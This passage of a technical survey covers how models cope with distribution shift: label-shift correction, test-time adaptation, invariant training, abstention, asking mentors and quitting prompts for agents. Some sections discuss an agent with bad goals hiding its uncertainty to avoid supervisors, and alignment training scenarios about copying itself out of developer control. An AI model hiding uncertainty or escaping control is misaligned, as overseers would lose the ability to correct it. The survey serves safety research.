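If 1% of the training patients had pneumonia and 10% of patients in the outbreak do, the training examples with pneumonia get a weight of 10/1 = 10 and the others 90/99 ≈ 0.91. The operator can retrain with these weights or, with less computation, multiply the model's predicted odds of pneumonia by 10/0.91 ≈ 11. For the patient with a fever and a cough, this raises the probability of pneumonia from 14% to 64%, which is correct for the outbreak.

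The equation accounts for the classifier's errors, so the classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but its answers do have to differ between labels. If it flagged 30% of patients with pneumonia and 25% of the rest, an error of one percentage point in the monthly rate would move the estimate of r by 20 points. If it flagged both groups equally often, the equation would have no unique solution. The training data must also contain every label that occurs in deployment.

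A second family of methods uses the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. In the expectation-maximisation algorithm, the operator guesses r, adjusts every patient's probability accordingly, takes the average as the new guess and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that in earlier comparisons this algorithm did better than the confusion-matrix methods, provided that developers first calibrated the model. It is guaranteed to reach the right answer only with the strongest form of calibration, in which the probability of every class is correct, not just that of the top one. The paper proposes a method that works with weaker calibration, starting from the labels of the most confident predictions and then updating the rest one at a time. In the paper's tests on two small image collections,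 this method consistently did better than expectation-maximisation.

All of these methods depend on p(x|y) staying the same. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) says this assumption is often too strong, for example when hospitals use different equipment. Suppose that pneumonia stays at 1%, but a new scanner leads the classifier to flag 15% of healthy patients instead of 5%. It will flag 15.75% of all patients, and the equation will give a pneumonia rate of about 13%, so the operator would adjust the model for an increase that hasn't happened.

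### Adapting the model as it runs

Test-time adaptation changes a model during deployment, using only the inputs it receives. The standard example is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed for networks with normalisation layers. Such a layer takes a feature x, subtracts its mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, then rescales and shifts the result with two learned numbers, γ and β:

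x′ = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Suppose that a feature averages 5 by day, with a standard deviation of 2, and that darkness lowers every value by 3. A typical night value is then 2, which becomes −1.5 if the layer uses the mean and deviation from the day. With the mean of the night images themselves it becomes 0, just as a typical day value does. Tent works on one batch of new images at a time:

1. It replaces μ and σ in every normalisation layer with the values for the current batch.
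2. It computes the model's predictions and their average entropy, which is low when the model is confident.
3. It adjusts γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, which affects the next batch.

γ and β make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Lower entropy is a reasonable target because confident predictions are usually more accurate. On CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur, the unadapted model got 40.8% wrong. Replacing μ and σ alone reduced this to 17.3%, and the full method reduced it to 14.3%.

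But entropy is just as low when a model is confidently wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and Tent raised the model's error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Methods that trained on the old labelled data and the new images together reduced it to 45.5% and 38.7%, so keeping the training data can be worthwhile.

In the extreme case, the model collapses to giving the same answer for every input. A model that called every image a cat with complete certainty would have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. Wang and colleagues guard against this by adjusting shared parameters for a whole batch instead of for each image separately, but a constant answer would also have zero entropy on a whole batch. Small errors can also accumulate, since each batch starts from the parameters left by the previous one.

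How often adapted models collapse depends on the test. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes models as "highly prone to collapse" over long periods and proposes resetting them. One of its tests cycles 20 times through four corruptions on which the unadapted model gets less than 10% right. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) found no collapse over 256 batches of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Their run was fairly short, and their model started out much more accurate (averaging 56% at the worst severity), so its confident answers were more often right.

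They also compared three methods across 75 combinations of corruption and severity:

| Method | Average gain in accuracy | Combinations where it did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing μ and σ only | 12.2 points | 6 to 7 of 75 |
| Tent | 13.3 points | 6 to 7 of 75 |
| EATA (Tent with a filter for unreliable images) | 12.3 points | 6 to 7 of 75 |

The uncertainty ranges of the three gains overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. Most of the benefit came from updating μ and σ, which doesn't involve learning from the model's own guesses. EATA's filter removed so much that EATA's accuracy differed from the simplest method's by only 0.09 points on average. Gains were largest for noise, at 26 to 28 points, and smallest for weather, at about 5.

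The harm from adaptation occurred mainly under mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and blur, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate and would have been better left uncorrected. An operator could therefore wait to adapt the model until a monitor detects a substantial shift. An adapted model is also no longer the one that passed the held-out test.

### Retraining on new labels

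New labels make correction much easier because they contain information about p(y|x) on Q. Of the remedies covered so far, only new labels handle concept shift. When labels arrive regularly, an operator can retrain the model every month or every year. Monitoring helps determine when to retrain, but the operator also has to decide how much of the old data to keep.

Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on many people's email, whose new user has marked only a few messages as spam. They propose minimising

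α · (error on new examples) + (1 − α) · (error on old examples)

At α = 0 the filter learns only from other people's email, and at α = 1 it learns only from the few new messages and may fit their quirks. The bound from the start of this section implies that the weighted error can differ from the true error on Q by at most (1 − α)(D + λ). If D + λ is 0.2, an α of 0.75 limits this difference to 5 percentage points. The best α also depends on how many examples of each kind there are. In experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate values did better than using only old data, only new data or equal weights for every example.

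If the correct outputs have changed completely, as with the swapped cats and dogs, every old example has the wrong label and α should be 1. Retraining also relies on the coming month resembling the months that supplied the new labels. It replaces the assumption that Q equals the original P with the assumption that Q equals a more recent distribution, which is usually safer but can fail in the same way.

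### Features that predict equally well everywhere

Before deployment, a developer may have no data from Q, labelled or not. One approach is to collect training data from several environments and keep only the patterns that hold equally well in all of them. Suppose that a model can diagnose a disease from a mark on the lung or from a stamp on the X-ray. The mark gives the right answer for 75% of patients in every hospital. The stamp gives it for 90% of patients in hospital A and 80% in hospital B. Ordinary training on equal numbers from both hospitals favours the stamp, which is right 85% of the time. If the stamp is right for only 10% of patients in hospital C, a model that uses the mark will still be right for 75% of patients there.

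Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this idea into a training rule. The model must learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. The stamp fails this condition because its reliability differs between A and B. It would have passed if both hospitals had used stamps in the same way, so the method works only if the training environments differ in the pattern that will later fail. The invariant model would also be less accurate than the ordinary one at a new hospital that resembles A, where it would be right for 75% of patients instead of 90%.

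A different kind of invariance requires the features themselves to have the same distribution in P and Q, in the hope that a classifier trained on one will then work on the other. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a counterexample in which the features match and the error on P is small, but the model still fails on Q. Matching the features can cause errors when label frequencies differ. Suppose half the day images show a pedestrian but only 10% of the night images do. If the features have the same distribution by day and by night, the classifier will report pedestrians equally often in both. If it is perfect by day, it will report them in half the night images, and at least 40% of its answers at night will be wrong.

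In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training on the pooled data, when tuned as carefully as its rivals, matched methods designed to carry over to new environments. This dampened enthusiasm for those methods, but a 2025 audit by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues makes the result harder to interpret. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited seldom penalise a model for relying on a spurious feature like the stamp, so invariant training has little chance to show an advantage. The audit doesn't establish that invariant training would do better on improved benchmarks.

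Correction did better in the 2026 results on corrupted images, but Guha Majumdar and Saha tested methods that receive unlabelled images from Q. Their gains of 12 to 13 points therefore don't contradict the 2021 finding. Even unlabelled inputs from deployment may help more than a clever way of training without them.

### Broadening the training data

A developer can also reduce the shift in advance by adding more of the inputs that might occur in deployment to the training data. If the camera's developer had trained it on equal numbers of day and night images, the mix would have matched the round-the-clock camera's, and D would have been zero. With at least some night images, the developer can measure and reduce the error at night. Broadening the training data assumes only that someone can foresee which kinds of input matter and obtain correct labels for them.

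The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* applies this to alignment training, which is meant to make an AI system act on the goals and values its developers intend. It treats unfamiliarity as a matter of degree, using forks as an example. If a network has trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies between familiar cases, and a fork with six lies just outside them in one respect. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several respects at once. The essay likens this last case to training a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour will extend to running the world.

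The essay proposes that developers add training scenarios about the decisions that worry them most. In one, a user argues persuasively that the system should copy itself out of its developer's control. In another, the system encounters a strong argument that its real goal differs from the one in its instructions. In a third, it realises that it could influence people to run the world in ways most of them would prefer. Developers would also vary irrelevant details, such as the setting and the length of the conversation. The essay cites a 2016 project in which widely varied colours, textures and lighting in a simulator greatly helped a system learn to fly in real buildings.

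These scenarios could be a small share of the training, so including them might take few resources. The essay argues that an explicit training signal about such decisions is better than relying on extrapolation from small, harmless tasks. This is plausible. In RiskAverseOOD, training on small gambles carried over only partly to enormous ones, which suggests that extrapolation alone is unreliable. But the essay acknowledges that little research has tested the idea on alignment directly. It also warns that the training could backfire. If developers reward a system for seeking power and then train it to conclude that it would never do so, the system might, if it reasons well, decide that the second lesson was false.

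The main objection is that the scenarios can never cover every case. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances can combine in more than a million ways, so 10,000 scenarios would cover less than 1% of them, and the circumstance that matters might not be among the twenty. Plaut's objection about the coffee robot's vase applies here too.

Broadening the training data can still be worthwhile if the system learns a rule instead of memorizing examples. A person who knows that a fork has tines and a handle can recognize forks they haven't seen. More varied examples make it harder for a wrong rule to fit them all, but a rule that fails only in situations nobody thought to include would still fit every example, however broad the training was.

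## Abstaining, asking for help and falling back

Even a system trained on broad data will receive inputs that its training didn't cover. If it has to answer every input, it will sometimes guess. Developers can instead let it abstain, ask a person for help or fall back on an action they know to be safe. Each option has drawbacks. For example, a system that abstained on every input would never give a wrong answer, but it would be useless, so a worthwhile guarantee has to limit needless abstention as well as errors.

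### Refusing a whole deployment

The bluntest way to abstain is to reject the deployment altogether. Klivans and colleagues call their version testable learning with distribution shift. An algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, then either rejects Q or accepts it and produces a model. For a chosen error rate ε and a small failure probability δ, it must satisfy two conditions:

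- Soundness: the probability that it accepts and produces a model with an error rate on Q above ε is at most δ.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

An algorithm must be both sound and complete to be useful, because one that rejected everything would still be sound and one that accepted everything would still be complete. Together, the two properties let a developer trust the model by default, subject to a check. This basic version assumes that some model in the developer's chosen family labels every input correctly under both P and Q, which rules out concept shift.

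One of the algorithms checks moments, which are averages of products of features. With two features, x₁ and x₂, the first few are the averages of x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². If any of them differs too much between P and Q, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled examples and uses the polynomial's sign as the label. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on P must nearly agree on Q.

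Moment matching can be far too strict. If x₁² averages 1 on P, one input in 10,000 with x₁ = 100 doubles the average. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) points out that moment matching can reject Q for a shift much smaller than ε. The paper measures shift by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. Its testable algorithms accept shifts of about size ε.

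### Refusing one input at a time

If half of a camera's images now come from the night, its operator would probably rather keep the daytime answers than switch the system off. PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), makes this possible. The algorithm again receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, but it produces a model together with a set of inputs on which the model will answer. It must satisfy

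probability of a wrong answer on an input from Q ≤ ε

probability of abstaining on an input from P ≤ ε

The limit on abstention applies to P because Q might consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs, and abstaining on all of them could be right. It still implies a limit for Q, because the probabilities of any set of inputs under P and Q differ by at most the total variation distance. The fraction of inputs from Q on which the system abstains is therefore at most that distance plus ε. For a camera that trained only on day images and now records half its images at night, the distance is 0.5, and the system may abstain on up to about half of all its images. If P and Q are the same, it abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

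The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses Q with full knowledge of P, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, as long as the correct label for each input stays the same. But the algorithm needs a sample of inputs from Q in advance.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removed that requirement. In its setting, inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary can insert unfamiliar inputs among ordinary ones drawn independently from a single distribution. The system answers or abstains on each input, then learns the correct label. Wrong answers and abstentions on ordinary inputs count as errors, but abstentions on inserted inputs do not.

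The results depend on the VC dimension of the family of models, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above some value, no below it" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give any single number either label but can never label the lower of two numbers "yes" and the higher one "no". Even with this simple family, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes from a system that must always answer. If the system can abstain, its total error over T inputs is at most about a constant times √(T ln T), however many inputs the adversary inserts. With a constant of 1, that is about 300 errors in 10,000 inputs (3%) and 3,700 in a million (0.4%). The method needs the correct label after every input, including those on which the system abstained, which few applications provide.

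### Putting a price on abstention

PQ learning limits errors and abstentions separately, but an operator may care more about their combined cost. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for each wrong answer and a smaller amount α for each abstention. Their method chooses when to abstain as follows:

1. It trains a model h that labels every training example correctly.
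2. It considers all the other models in the family that also label every training example correctly. As far as the training data show, any of them could be the truth.
3. For each possible choice of abstentions on the new inputs, it finds the highest average cost that any of these candidates would imply.
4. It picks the choice for which this highest cost is lowest.

None of the steps requires labels from Q. Kalai and Kanade note that a simpler rule, abstaining wherever the candidates disagree, can lead to abstaining on everything even when P and Q are the same. Suppose there are 100 new inputs and 100 candidates, each of which differs from h on a different single input. The candidates then disagree on every input. With α at 0.1, abstaining on all of them gives an average loss of 0.1 per input. The method instead answers them all, which gives an average loss of at most 0.01, because h makes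 only one mistake whichever candidate is correct.

With n labelled examples, n new inputs and a family of VC dimension d, the expected cost per input is at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

where TV is the total variation distance. For the camera that trained only on day images, with α = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Without abstention the cost could be as high as 0.5, if the model got every night image wrong. The VC dimension of a large neural network is usually far greater than 10, which makes the bound too loose to be informative.

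A more general form of the bound replaces the total variation distance with the amount by which Q exceeds k times P, and multiplies the last term by k. Suppose instead that 10% of the camera's training images were taken at night. Night images are then five times as common in use as in training, so with k = 5 the excess is zero. With a million examples, the bound drops from about 0.040 to 0.002. The system hardly needs to abstain, because it can learn to label night images from those in its training data. Abstaining is most valuable for inputs that were rare or absent in training.

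### The computing cost

Both the original PQ algorithm and Kalai and Kanade's method for classification depend on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting model for any labelled dataset. Finding that model is NP-hard for many simple families of models, so no known fast method always works. Kalai and Kanade suggest using ordinary neural network training instead, though without the guarantee. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), Kalai and Kanade also showed that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to an older problem called reliable learning. That problem also seems hard, since researchers believe it takes time exponential in the square root of the number of features for models that separate two classes with a flat boundary.

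Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan avoided the obstacle by assuming that the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. Their PQ algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the new inputs than on the training inputs, as x₁² was in the example with the extreme input. It abstains on the inputs where that polynomial is extreme, then repeats the search until it finds no such polynomial. For flat boundaries and noiseless labels, the running time is polynomial in the number of features for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks.

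Klivans and colleagues show that for another family, in which the labels depend on whether an input lies inside a convex region, ordinary learning takes time of roughly 2^√m for m features, while testable learning takes at least about 2^m. With 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are about a thousand and 10³⁰. PQ learning faces the same obstacle, because any PQ algorithm can be used to build a testable one.

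### Selective prediction when the data shift

Developers more often let a model answer whenever its confidence is above a threshold set with labelled examples. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how many examples it takes to certify such a system and what happens to the certificate when the data change. They report precision, the share of the system's answers that are right, and coverage, the share of inputs it answers.

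Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that precision is at least 90%. If the system makes no errors, 29 answered examples are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is less than 0.05. But a system with a true error rate of 5% will probably make some errors, so it needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of passing. Certifying fifty groups at once, such as fifty tools that an agent can use, takes 450 examples per group. If the true error rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407, because 9% is hard to distinguish from the 10% limit.

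A strict precision target can also leave few cases for the system to handle itself. For an agent that chose the right tool call 83% of the time, the certified share of calls was 100% at a target of 70%, 79% at a target of 80% and only 17% at a target of 90%. For a more accurate comment moderator, the certified share was still 97% at the 90% target.

The certificates hold only for the distribution that supplied the examples. Priye and colleagues tested them under shift on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which are out of scope because they match none of its functions. When 30% of requests were out of scope, the old policy's precision was 0.753, below the target of 0.90. Reweighting the examples with the exact change in label frequencies raised precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. An operator would normally have to estimate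 the change, and with estimated weights the system answered 68.7% of requests with a precision of 0.867, still below the target. Per 1,000 requests, the estimated weights give about 230 more answers than the exact ones and about 60 more errors.

Concept shift was much harder to repair. The researchers simulated it by turning some of the model's confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Reweighting can't help when the inputs stay the same. When the shift affected 5% of these answers, new labels from deployment restored precision to 0.913, but coverage fell to 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed the test and the system stopped answering. Stopping is the right response once the operator has noticed the problem, but a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Until the monitor detected the shift, the system would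 have kept answering under a certificate that was no longer valid. A confidence threshold offers little protection here, because the new errors are among the model's most confident answers.

### Moving gradually to a fallback

With a threshold, a tiny change in an input can turn a full answer into none. *TrustMix*, a method by Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), makes the transition gradual. It blends the model's prediction with a fallback prediction that the developer has stated in advance:

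p(y|x) = T(x) · p_model(y|x) + (1 − T(x)) · p_fallback(y|x)

The trust weight T(x) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the input is from the training data, measured by the Mahalanobis distance between their features. A small neural network computes the weight. Its connection strengths are all positive, which guarantees that trust never increases with distance and approaches zero at extreme distances.

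When the model predicts a number, the default fallback is a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the model's own predictions on the training data. Suppose that a weather model's training predictions average 10 °C with a standard deviation of 8. For an unfamiliar location it predicts 40 °C with a standard deviation of 2, and the trust weight is 0.25. The blended mean is

0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5 °C

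and the variance is

0.25 × 2² + 0.75 × 8² + 0.25 × 0.75 × (40 − 10)² ≈ 218

which is a standard deviation of about 15 °C. Most of it comes from the last term, the disagreement between the model and the fallback. A confident forecast has become a vague one, which is more honest about an unfamiliar place.

TrustMix learns the trust weight from held-out familiar data alone, because even familiar inputs vary in their distance from the training examples. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most distant of these inputs, performance under shift usually fell much more than when they removed the same number at random.

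The scores here are negative log-likelihoods, which are lower when a model gives more probability to the right answer. On corrupted photographs of faces, TrustMix improved the median score from 8.36 to 1.57, compared with 2.12 for a simpler method that widens the model's uncertainty with distance. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, it did not help one leading model, which scored 3.25 without it and 3.28 with it. The benefit depends on whether distance predicts error. The rank correlation between the two was positive on every task but ranged from 0.49 for the faces to 0.08 for data on ships' engine power.

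TrustMix makes its fallback explicit, but the fallback is still an assumption. If unfamiliar places are systematically hotter than familiar ones, a forecast that drifts back towards 10 °C will be wrong. TrustMix also blends predictions, and blending actions in the same way could be dangerous, because a car that averages a swerve to the left with a swerve to the right drives straight into the obstacle.

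### Asking a mentor

The hardest cases for agents are those in which a single mistake is permanent. Plaut illustrates them with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which an agent must choose between two actions without knowing which is which. One gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other gives a reward of 0 forever. Most learning algorithms with guarantees work by trying every action, which doesn't help here because the agent can't go back. Trying every action would also be unacceptable for a robotic surgeon. The agent could solve the problem by asking one question of someone who knows the answer.

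Plaut and his co-authors turned this idea into a theorem in 2025. They model the world as a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. Actions can have permanent effects, and the agent cannot start over. At any step it can ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do in the current state. Regret is the difference between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's. Their algorithm guarantees that both the regret per step and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of steps grows.

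The central assumption is local generalization, which means that the agent can apply what it learned in one state to similar states, but less reliably the more they differ. The agent therefore asks for help when the current state is unlike anything it has experienced, and otherwise follows a standard learning algorithm.

A simplified case shows why both rates can fall. Suppose each state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent copies the mentor's nearest demonstration. If that demonstration is a distance r away, the agent loses at most r in total future reward by copying it, including any loss from things that can't be undone. The agent asks for help whenever the nearest demonstration is more than r away.

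- Any two states in which it asks are more than r apart, so it asks at most 1/r + 1 times.
- In every other state it loses at most r, so its regret over T steps is at most rT.

Setting r to 1/√T makes both limits about √T. In 10,000 steps the agent asks at most about 100 times, or 1% of the time, and in a million steps at most about 1,000 times, or 0.1%. The actual theorem covers far more complicated worlds but needs further assumptions, such as a finite VC dimension.

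The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be careless. Plaut also acknowledges that the algorithm needs a perfect measure of similarity between states, which is unrealistic. In CoinRun, a measure that ignored the coin would treat the changed levels as familiar, so the agent would never ask the mentor for help.

### Too many requests and slow answers

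An agent may ask for help too often for years even if its rate of asking eventually reaches zero. If each state in the simplified case were ten numbers instead of one, dividing the range of each number into only ten parts would give ten billion combinations, and the agent might need a demonstration for a large share of them.

Requests for help also tend to arrive together, so help is scarcest during a widespread shift, when agents need it most. Suppose each agent makes 100 decisions an hour and asks about 1% of them, and a supervisor needs five minutes per request. One supervisor can then serve at most 12 agents. If a website that all the agents use changes its layout and the rate of asking jumps to 20%, each agent makes 20 requests an hour, and the supervisor can't keep up with even one agent.

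Plaut replies that, at least where the stakes are high, nobody should deploy agents that people can't partly supervise. He concedes that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. Another AI system could answer the requests for help faster, but it may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs. When supervisors are slow to respond, he proposes that the agent do nothing, or follow a fallback, until help arrives. This works for an agent that is about to delete a file, but a car that has half a second to react needs a fallback that is safe without any help.

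### Acting cautiously without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut study that situation in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025). Their agent has a policy that works well on familiar inputs and unpredictably on others. At each step it either commits (follows the policy) or abstains for a reward of 0. Committing may bring a gain or a very large loss, and the agent finds out which only by committing.

Each input is a point in space, and the origin represents a completely familiar input, for which committing has a positive reward. The key assumption is that rewards don't drop suddenly. If r(x) is the reward for committing on input x, then for some constant L

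|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

This limits how bad an experiment can be. If the reward at the origin is 1 and L is 2, committing can't do harm within a distance of 0.5, and at a distance of 3 it can lose at most 5.

The algorithm divides the space into small bins. In each bin near the origin, the agent commits until it has enough evidence that committing there is harmful. Beyond a certain radius it always abstains, even in bins where committing would have been beneficial. The radius grows with the number of steps the agent will run. The agent could lose 50 from ten experiments at a distance of 3, which is a lot over 100 steps but very little over a million.

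Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's regret per step, compared with the best possible choices, approaches zero. Their proof still needs a weaker form of the i.i.d. assumption, in which the deployment distribution can be very different from the training distribution but can't change during deployment. They also show that no algorithm can succeed if every input is far from the origin, because the agent then has nowhere safe to experiment. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is most informative when there are few.

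The model assumes that abstaining is safe, but stopping can be harmful, as when a car halts in the fast lane or a robotic surgeon freezes during an operation. The fallback then has to be a skilled action, such as pulling over or closing the incision, and developers have to build and test it. It also has to work in situations they didn't foresee, since that is when the agent will use it. A simple fallback with few requirements, such as slowing down, is more likely to work in such situations than a second learned policy, which could fail on the same inputs as the first.

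Abstaining can also harm the people the system declines to serve. Kalai and Kanade warn that abstention can be unfair to some groups, and that it shouldn't become an excuse for not collecting representative data about them.

### Letting language models quit

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and code, can stop partway through a task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri and colleagues tested whether telling agents they can quit makes them safer. They ran 12 models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks, using three prompts for each task. The ordinary prompt describes the tools and asks for the next action or a final answer, without mentioning quitting. The "simple quit" prompt adds that the agent may quit at any time. The "specified quit" prompt also lists when it must quit, such as when it can't rule out negative consequences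 or needs more information to act safely. Another language model scored every run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

| Prompt | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Specified quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The specified prompt raised safety by about 13% of the scale and lowered helpfulness by 1%. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models gained 0.64 points in safety on average, more than the open-weight Llama and Qwen models, though some of them also lost more helpfulness. Taken literally, the instruction to quit whenever negative consequences are possible would rule out almost any action. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the models applied it with some judgement.

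The experiment doesn't show that quitting caused the improvement. As Plaut points out, any prompt that mentions safety might have made the agents more careful, and the researchers had not yet tested a safety prompt without the option to quit. They also used only one benchmark, and its tasks were risky but not necessarily unfamiliar, so the result is better evidence of general caution than of an ability to recognise distribution shift. Still, this is the easiest of the cautious responses to adopt, because it only requires adding a few sentences to a prompt.

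### Systems that do not want to ask

These methods for agents all assume that the agent will ask or stop when its rule tells it to. An agent with bad goals might hide its uncertainty, because a supervisor who looked closely would interfere. Plaut agrees that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking, but he says his approach is meant to shape an agent during training, not to catch a hostile one afterwards. If training leaves the agent uncertain about its objective, it has a reason to ask, since the answer helps it pursue that objective.

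The answer depends on training producing that uncertainty. An agent that has settled on the wrong goal has no reason to consult a supervisor and may have reason to avoid one, so something outside the agent has to decide when it stops. A separate program can hand control to a person at random moments, or after a task has run too long, whether or not the agent reports doubt. The best method in the CoinRun comparison worked this way.

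## When expected loss favours trusting the training data

Under a simple test from decision theory, a system should act on its learned behaviour when the expected loss from doing so is lower than the expected loss from abstaining, asking for help or switching to a fallback. The test applies whether the system's own rule or an outside program decides when to stop it. No single published work seems to use this test to make the whole case for trusting the training data by default, but one can assemble the case from work on classifiers that may decline to answer and from the philosophy of induction.

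### The rule and a worked example

The rule for a single input comes from a result Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two labels. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the classifier should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answer "no" when it is below c, and abstain in between. If c is 0.2, the classifier should answer "yes" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so it doesn't need an exact figure. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states that, for any loss function, the classifier should answer when its best available answer has a lower expected loss than abstaining.

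Both versions use the probabilities that hold where the system is in use. An operator who suspects a shift doesn't know them and has to average over the two possibilities:

expected loss of acting = L × [ (1 − s) · e₀ + s · e₁ ]

Here L is the cost of an error, s is the operator's credence (degree of belief) that the data have shifted, and e₀ and e₁ are the error rates without and with a shift. Suppose that s is 5%, the error rates are 2% and 40%, and an error costs 100. Acting then costs

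100 × (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40) = 3.9

on average. If caution costs 10, the system should act. The operator doesn't have to believe that Q equals P to reach this conclusion. A 5% credence in a shift is simply too low to change the decision, and with these costs it would have to exceed (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.38 ≈ 21% to do so.

Now add a detector that catches 80% of shifts and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has shifted. It will raise an alarm on 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75% of occasions, and Bayes' rule gives the credence in each case:

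| Evidence | Credence in a shift | Expected cost of acting |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 5% | 3.9 |
| Alarm | 0.04 / 0.0875 ≈ 46% | 19.4 |
| No alarm | 0.01 / 0.9125 ≈ 1% | 2.4 |

If the loss from acting cautiously is between 2.4 and 19.4, the best policy is to trust the learned behaviour unless the alarm goes off. Trust is therefore the default because it reduces expected loss, not because it was assumed. When the loss from caution is 10, this policy has an expected loss of about 3.1 per decision, compared with 3.9 for ignoring the detector and 10 for constant caution.

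When a detector is poor, even an alarm may not justify caution. If the detector catches only 20% of shifts, the credence in a shift after an alarm is about 17%, and the expected loss from acting is 8.6. A system whose expected loss from caution is 10 should therefore carry on.

### When an error costs a hundred times as much

Suppose an error causes a loss of 10,000 and caution still causes a loss of 10. The expected loss from acting now is 390 without a detector, about 1,940 after a detector raises an alarm and about 240 when it raises none. Caution has the lower expected loss in all three cases, so it becomes the default.

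Distribution shift is only part of the reason. With an error rate of 2% on familiar inputs, the expected loss from acting would be 200 even if the operator were certain that nothing had changed, so this system is too inaccurate for the job. A fairer test is a system that errs on 0.05% of familiar inputs, for which the expected loss from acting without a shift is 5. A 5% chance of a shift still raises that loss to about 205, and the absence of an alarm lowers it only to about 49. To justify acting when there is no alarm, the probability of a shift would have to fall below about 0.13%, which would require the detector to catch about 98% of shifts. At the same false-alarm rate, the detectors that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet models caught fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images on average.

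### Where the 5% comes from

Nothing in the training data supplies the 5%. An operator might take it from the record of earlier deployments. If 4 of the last 100 brought a harmful shift, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance for the next one at

(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains this rule with draws from an urn of white and black balls in an unknown proportion, where every proportion is equally likely at the start. Using the rule here treats the next deployment as another draw from the same urn. The operator therefore replaces the assumption that future inputs resemble past ones with the assumption that future deployments resemble past ones.

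The 5% in the original example is the chance of a shift bad enough to raise the error rate to 40%. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) quotes the statistician David Hand, who thought the assumption of matching distributions "perhaps more often incorrect than correct", but his remark covers any mismatch, and many mismatches do little harm. Someone who used it to justify a credence of 50% in the example would get an expected loss of 21 from acting, twice that of caution. The operator doesn't need a precise figure, because any credence below 21% leads to the same decision.

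### Exchangeability

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made precise the judgement that new cases are like old ones. Observations are exchangeable for a person if reordering them doesn't change the probability that person assigns to the sequence. Suppose someone draws balls from the urn, putting each one back. White then black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does black then white. The order doesn't matter, but the draws aren't independent for this person, because one white ball raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3.

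De Finetti's theorem connects this with the i.i.d. assumption. As Vovk (2025) writes it in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, with a change of letters, the probability measure R of any infinite exchangeable sequence has the form

R = ∫ F^∞ μ(dF)

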